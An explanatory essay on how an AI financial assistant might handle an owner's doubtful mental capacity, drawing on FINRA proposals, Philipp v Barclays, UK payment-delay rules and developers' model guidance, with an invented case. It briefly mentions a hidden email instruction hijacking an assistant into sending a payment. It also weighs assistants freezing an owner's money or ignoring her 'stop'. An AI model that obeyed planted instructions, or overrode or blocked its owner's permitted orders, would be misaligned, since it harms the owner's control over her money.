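In January, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) asked for comments on longer holds and on calling trusted contacts "emergency contacts". On 13 August, FINRA (2026) filed a revised proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would let firms delay a transaction for up to ten business days if they suspect fraud against an adult of any age, and hold a transaction by an older or impaired customer for up to 145 business days (29 weeks). As of 1 December, FINRA's *Notices* had not listed these changes as adopted.

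Adult protective services workers told FINRA that their investigations can take more than a year. InvestmentNews reports that the head of the American Securities Association objected to months-long freezes on investors "who have done everything right". A mistaken 29-week hold could do more damage than many scams, for example if the money was for a care home.

The Financial Exploitation Prevention Act would let mutual funds pause suspicious withdrawals by older and vulnerable investors. The bill passed the House 414 to 2, according to InvestmentNews' *House passes bipartisan bill to shield seniors from investment fraud* (2026), and later passed the Senate unanimously.

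### Philipp v Barclays and payment delays in Britain

English law puts more weight on the customer's order. In 2018 a fraudster convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that he was helping the authorities to protect their savings. Barclays sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates on her instructions. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK plc* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to question the payments, because a bank must carry out its customer's clear and valid order promptly, even if the order is unwise. The court left her free to argue that Barclays should have tried harder to recover the money.

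Mrs Philipp's lawyers had relied on the *Quincecare* duty, which requires a bank to stop and make inquiries when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that an agent, such as a company director, is using an account to defraud its owner. The court reasoned that an agent has no authority to defraud the person he acts for, so his order may not be the customer's. That reasoning did not apply to Mrs Philipp, because she gave the orders herself.

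An AI assistant does not fit exactly into either situation. If an owner approves a transfer on her screen, the order is hers. If a hidden instruction in an email caused the assistant to send the order, the bank would have the same reason to doubt it as an order from a dishonest director, although the assistant is not a legal agent. The ruling also leaves open what a bank should do when it has good reason to think a customer does not understand her order, because Mrs Philipp's capacity was not in dispute.

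UK regulations that took effect on 30 October 2024 let banks delay payments they suspect are fraudulent, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). A bank must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day, and can delay the payment while it contacts the customer or others, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons and what it needs from her, according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*. The delay can last no longer than necessary, and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the order. Lewis Silkin's *UK government makes regulations to give banks power to delay and investigate* (2024) gives romance scams as one of the reasons for the change.

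The bank can use this power only if it suspects fraud by someone other than the payer. If a woman gives her church £5,000 because she has forgotten that she gave the same sum last week, nobody has deceived her, so the bank cannot use it.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most people tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 a claim. This gives banks a financial reason to delay suspicious payments. The rule would not have helped Mrs Philipp, whose money went abroad.

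### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (September 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires a model working unattended to stay within a scope agreed with the user. The scope can set spending limits and points at which the model must ask before continuing. It must also include a "shutdown timer", a time or condition after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope. This is a better default than working until told to stop when the user has forgotten her instructions. However, if the model pays her care agency, the agency goes unpaid when the timer runs out and nobody responds.

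Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to be especially careful just before a destructive action, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is worthwhile. It also says that if a model notices that no human is aware that a process is still running, it can stop the work in an orderly way or seek human attention. This guidance is well suited to tasks that continue after everyone has forgotten the original instruction. If a legal choice endangers only the user, however, the constitution generally favours the user's autonomy.

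OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to take account of users' vulnerability, mostly in conversation. OpenAI's October 2025 update covered delusions, mania and emotional reliance. Anthropic warns its models not to assume from inconclusive clues that a user is a child, and the same caution would make sense for dementia. In August 2025 OpenAI described plans for a trusted contact whom ChatGPT might reach in a severe crisis if the user had opted in. The plan concerned people in acute distress, whose situation is quite different from that of a person with dementia who calmly signs away her savings.

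None of this is a procedure for when an owner loses capacity. Someone would still have to decide which bills to keep paying, who may give instructions and how the owner gets control back.

### How a "stop" reaches sub-agents, shops and banks

An owner who tells her assistant to stop expects everything to stop. But the assistant may have passed work to other AI agents, given shops permission to charge her, and stored access to a dozen accounts. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, make revocability part of their definition of delegation to an AI agent, and would allow an online platform to refuse any agent that keeps acting after the user has revoked its access. A complete revocation would take several steps:

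1. The assistant cancels its own scheduled tasks and anything waiting for approval.
2. It tells its sub-agents to stop and also cancels their credentials, in case one misses the message.
3. It revokes the access tokens, or digital keys, that let it into her accounts. Some services check a token without contacting whoever issued it, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires.
4. It tells the bank and any business that charges her automatically that their permission has ended.
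5. It reports back on what it could not stop, such as a share purchase that has already gone through.

An expiry date on a mandate works even if the message cancelling it gets lost. A shop that checks only a signature and an expiry date cannot tell that the owner changed her mind yesterday, but if the mandate lasts a month, the shop could go on charging her for at most a month. Without an expiry date, it might do so for years.

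In the United States, a customer can stop a recurring payment from her bank account by telling the bank, even by phone, at least three business days beforehand. The bank may ask for written confirmation, and her order lapses if she doesn't send it within 14 days. Someone with a failing memory could easily make the call and then forget to send the confirmation. An assistant could write it for her, but not if she has just switched the assistant off.

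Anthropic's constitution says that when an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, and that delegation down a chain of agents cannot expand anyone's authority. An assistant should therefore not release a large payment just because a sub-agent reports that the person said yes.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority or whether anyone validly granted that authority. It proposes a registry that ties each agent to a legal person, along with machine-readable legal terms that software checks before every action. A bank could then see at once that an attorney's authority had ended, but not that an owner had lost capacity unless someone had recorded it. The paper lists real-world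 testing among its open questions.

A bank or shop may also be able to block the assistant. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), an American court's preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity points towards requiring the platform's permission as well as the user's. Such a requirement could protect a user whose assistant has been hijacked, but it could also cut off someone who can no longer use their bank's website without help.

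### Continue, freeze, narrow or hand over

When it is unclear whether a person still has capacity, their assistant could carry on as before, stop everything, limit itself to essential payments and steps that are easy to undo, or hand control to their attorney.

| Policy | Bills | Exploitation | Privacy | If the doubt was mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Paid | Any thief's instruction keeps running | Nobody new learns anything | No harm done |
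| Freeze | Care and insurance may lapse | Stops most theft through the assistant | Unpaid creditors may alert others | A capable owner loses the use of her money |
| Narrow | Usual ones paid | Stops large thefts, misses padded bills | A contact learns of a concern | Mostly delay and irritation |
| Hand over | Paid if the attorney acts promptly | Depends on the attorney's honesty | The attorney sees a great deal | A capable owner must reclaim control |

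Continuing makes sense while doubt about the person's capacity is slight. Freezing can leave someone without care visits within a week, even though it looks cautious and a company's lawyers might like it best. It is rarely suitable except for a few hours after a thief has taken over an account.

Limiting the assistant to essential transactions is the best choice while capacity is in doubt, provided that "essential" is defined. A starting point in English law is section 7 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, under which a person who lacks capacity to contract must still pay a reasonable price for necessary goods and services, meaning those suited to their way of life and actual needs. Food, heating, insurance and care would normally qualify. A taxi to a café might also qualify for a woman who has gone there every day for ten years.

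The assistant also needs limits on how much it can pay. If it pays the care agency up to 10% more than usual without question, a dishonest manager could add $180 to every $1,800 monthly bill and collect an extra $2,160 a year. Comparing each bill with the visits that carers made would catch more of this overcharging than a lower limit would.

Restricting what the assistant does works badly as a permanent arrangement. After a year of unexplained restrictions, an owner who still has capacity has in effect lost control of part of her money without a hearing. If she lacks capacity, nobody is making the decisions the assistant avoids, such as whether to sell her house. Once a loss of capacity seems lasting, someone with a valid power of attorney should take over. If the owner never appointed anyone, the company's staff should contact the person she named or adult protective services, because only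 a human can start court proceedings for her.

This policy would let usual bills be paid without a new approval each time, unlike GCAC, the dementia-care system whose fixed rules block anything nobody has authorised. Nobody has run a trial of the four policies, so the ranking is a judgement based on the risks of each.

### Can an assistant judge capacity at all?

Many people would say that an assistant can't decide whether its owner has lost capacity. A finding of incapacity takes away a person's right to run her own life, and the detectors studied so far would mostly flag people who are not impaired. The owner cannot question software as she could question a doctor in court, and the company that provides the assistant may profit from either finding.

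But an assistant can't entirely avoid judging capacity, because carrying out every order means treating its owner as capable each time. People without medical training also form views on capacity as part of their work. A lawyer may rely on her own observations under the new Rule 1.14, and should consider how the client explains his decision, whether it fits his long-term commitments, and whether support would help. She should not ordinarily rely on a diagnosis alone. A broker may base its belief that a younger customer is impaired on what it has observed in dealing with him. English carers who help a person without formal authority must take reasonable steps to establish whether that person has capacity.

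A lawyer who makes a mistake can lose her licence, and FINRA requires firms to record who placed a hold and why. An assistant has no licence, so a named person at the company would have to be responsible for its mistakes.

An assistant's suspicions should trigger only questions and short delays, and a human should decide on any longer delay. Even for these steps, the assistant often does not need to judge the owner's capacity. British banks ask whether somebody is deceiving the customer, and American brokers ask whether somebody is exploiting her. Similarly, the assistant should question a large payment to a stranger regardless of the owner's age.

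Short delays could still add up to a freeze. An assistant that held every order for four days would control most of its owner's life without ever declaring her incapable. It should therefore delay each order only once and keep a record of all delays that the owner and someone she has chosen can read.

### Arrangements to make while the owner is well

Most of these problems are easier if the owner has made some choices in advance. When she first gives her assistant access to money, it could ask her:

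- which payments are essential, and up to what amount;
- whom it may contact about a concern, with a second person in case the first is the problem;
- what it may tell them, for instance that it has held a payment, but not to whom;
- who holds her power of attorney, if anyone, and where the document is;
- what should happen to the essential payments if she switches the assistant off.

A good answer to the last question would be to move them to ordinary automatic payments at her bank. She could then stop the assistant at any time without losing her carers, and nobody would have to decide whether she had the capacity to stop it.

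The assistant should also ask her to reconfirm her instructions from time to time. Once a year seems reasonable for essentials like the gas bill, where monthly requests would be tiresome, and every three or six months for gifts and investments. If she does not answer, the assistant should pause gifts and investments, continue essential payments, and tell her contact that she has not replied.

At the yearly review, the assistant could ask about each instruction, for example, "What is the $200 a month for?" A woman who answers that it feeds the dogs at the shelter has confirmed the instruction and shown that she understands it, whereas pressing a "yes, keep everything" button would show very little about her understanding. Forgetting what the money is for does not by itself make the gift invalid, so if she can't remember, the assistant can explain it and ask whether she wants to continue. Reviewing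 twelve instructions at two minutes each takes less than half an hour.

The owner and her future attorney should also rehearse the handover while she is well. Once a year, with her permission, the attorney could sign in, see a list of instructions without the conversations behind them, and check that the bank accepts the power of attorney. If the bank refuses it, the problem is much easier to deal with then than in the week after a stroke.

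### One owner, from first instruction to recovery

In this invented case, a woman of 79 lives alone in an American state that has adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. Each month for five years, her assistant has paid her bills of $3,100, given $200 to an animal shelter and invested the rest of her $4,500 income, usually $1,200. She has $160,000 in a brokerage account. A word in brackets after each step shows whether it rests mainly on law, evidence or judgement.

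**In the ordinary years**, the assistant follows all three instructions, since she is presumed capable and the choices are hers (law). She agrees to its suggestion that she keep enough cash for three months of bills, or $9,300, before investing more, because investing every spare dollar would leave nothing to fix a broken boiler (judgement).

A woman tells the assistant to sell investments and send $40,000 to a new friend, a man she met online three weeks ago and has never seen. He says he needs the money by Friday and has asked her to keep it private.

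The assistant does not send the money that day (judgement). Under the obey-or-check rule, even a 1% chance of losing the whole sum is an expected loss of $400, far more than a phone call costs. The assistant tells her that urgency, secrecy and a friend she has never met are common signs of a romance scam (evidence). It then asks her to explain in her own words what the money is for and what she would do if she never got it back, because capacity to make the decision includes understanding and weighing its consequences (law).

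She can only repeat that he needs it by Friday. The assistant rings her sister, the contact she chose, and reports that it has held a large payment (judgement). It gives no name or amount because she never agreed to share them. It also counts any smaller payments to the same man towards the $40,000, so he can't collect the money in pieces (judgement).

The assistant should limit its own delay to four business days, the British limit (judgement). If she still wants to pay after that and the doubts remain, it should decline to send the money itself and put her in touch with an employee of the brokerage firm. The firm may place a hold if it reasonably believes that somebody is exploiting her (law). Declining is fair only if she can reach a human, because an owner who can no longer use the phone or get to a branch would be unable to make the payment at all.

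On the Thursday she loses her temper and tells the assistant to stop everything. She might mean its questions, the payments, or the assistant altogether. It immediately cancels the pending transfer, the next donation and the next investment. This rule is based on agency law, which lets a principal revoke authority by giving notice. The assistant does not test her capacity first, which is a judgement based on how easily she can restart all of these later.

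The bills are harder to handle. The assistant asks only whether she also wants to stop paying for her care visits, which would then end. "I said everything," she answers. When she set up the assistant, she chose to have essential bills move to automatic payments at her bank if she ever switched it off. The assistant makes that change, tells her how to cancel the payments and stops reading her messages (judgement).

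If she had made no such choice, the assistant should still stop, and should tell her and her sister the same day which bills fall due and when. Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent acting for a user has no entitlements of its own and only exercises the user's. On that view, it has no separate right to keep paying for her own good. The opposing argument is that she could lose the house over a missed insurance payment, and that a person who is ill may not mean what she says. But she could not tell an assistant that ignores "stop" because it doubts her from one that is malfunctioning.

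A week later, someone writes from her phone that he is her son and has power of attorney. He says she is in hospital with an infection and very confused. He wants to see her accounts and asks for $6,000 to "handle things".

Being her son gives him no authority over her money (law). Someone at the company asks him for a power of attorney. He has none to show, so the assistant sends no money and reveals nothing about her accounts (law). If he had a notarised one, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act would generally give the company seven business days after receiving it to accept it or ask for more proof, such as his sworn certification (law). Caution is also sensible because adult children are the largest group of known thieves in banks' reports, though most sons who write such messages are probably telling the truth (evidence).

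The company's staff can use his news even if they cannot rely on his authority. They pass it to her sister, who confirms that she is in hospital (judgement). If he had asked only for a suspicious payment to be held a little longer, the staff could have looked into that without any document, since he would not gain money from a short wait (judgement).

The sister finds a durable power of attorney signed four years earlier. It names a niece as attorney, took effect immediately, and covers banking and investments but does not mention gifts. The company confirms that the document is valid and gives the niece her own access, so that the records show which orders came from her (law and judgement).

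The assistant sends the niece a list of all the instructions, the bills now on automatic payment, the $40,000 request and the two promises it made about privacy. It does not send the five years of conversation (judgement). She restarts the assistant's bill payments and cancels the automatic ones in the same session, so that nobody is paid twice. She leaves the investments off in case her aunt needs more care (judgement), and the donation off because the power of attorney does not authorise gifts (law). Her aunt's Social Security benefit stays outside her control because the Social Security Administration appoints its own representatives and does not accept a power of attorney (law).

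Her aunt can still give instructions too. Under the new Rule 1.14, a lawyer keeps taking direction from a client who has given someone power of attorney, unless the client has arranged otherwise or is unable to give direction. Normally, only a court-appointed guardian gives instructions in the client's place, and only for decisions within the guardian's authority. If the aunt has a clear morning in hospital and asks for the shelter to get its $200, an assistant under a similar rule would take that instruction from her (judgement).

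**Recovery.** The hospital treats the infection, and the confusion turns out to have been delirium. Six weeks after the $40,000 order, she is home and thinking clearly. The law presumes that she has capacity, so she doesn't have to pass a test before the assistant follows her instructions again (law). Because delirium sometimes clears only partly, the assistant offers to go through the larger decisions with her on two different days (evidence), but she can refuse.

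It shows her what stopped, who asked for what, and who decided. The shelter has missed two donations, totalling $400. Two monthly investments of $1,200 each have stayed in cash, one for up to six weeks and the other for about two. At 5% a year, the delay has cost her about $9. Her carers came back as soon as she did. She restarts the donation, keeps the niece's power in place and allows the assistant to invest $600 a month instead of everything left over. She could also cancel the power, if she understands what that means (law). The company keeps the record of those weeks but removes any mark against her judgement (judgement).

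She still wants to send the $40,000. She may be entirely capable and still deceived. About half of the people without dementia who spoke to the fake government agency went along with it (evidence). The assistant can repeat its warning, and the brokerage firm can review the order again. But both now have to treat her like any other customer who has fallen for a stranger online, and if neither finds grounds for a hold, she has the right to send the money (law).
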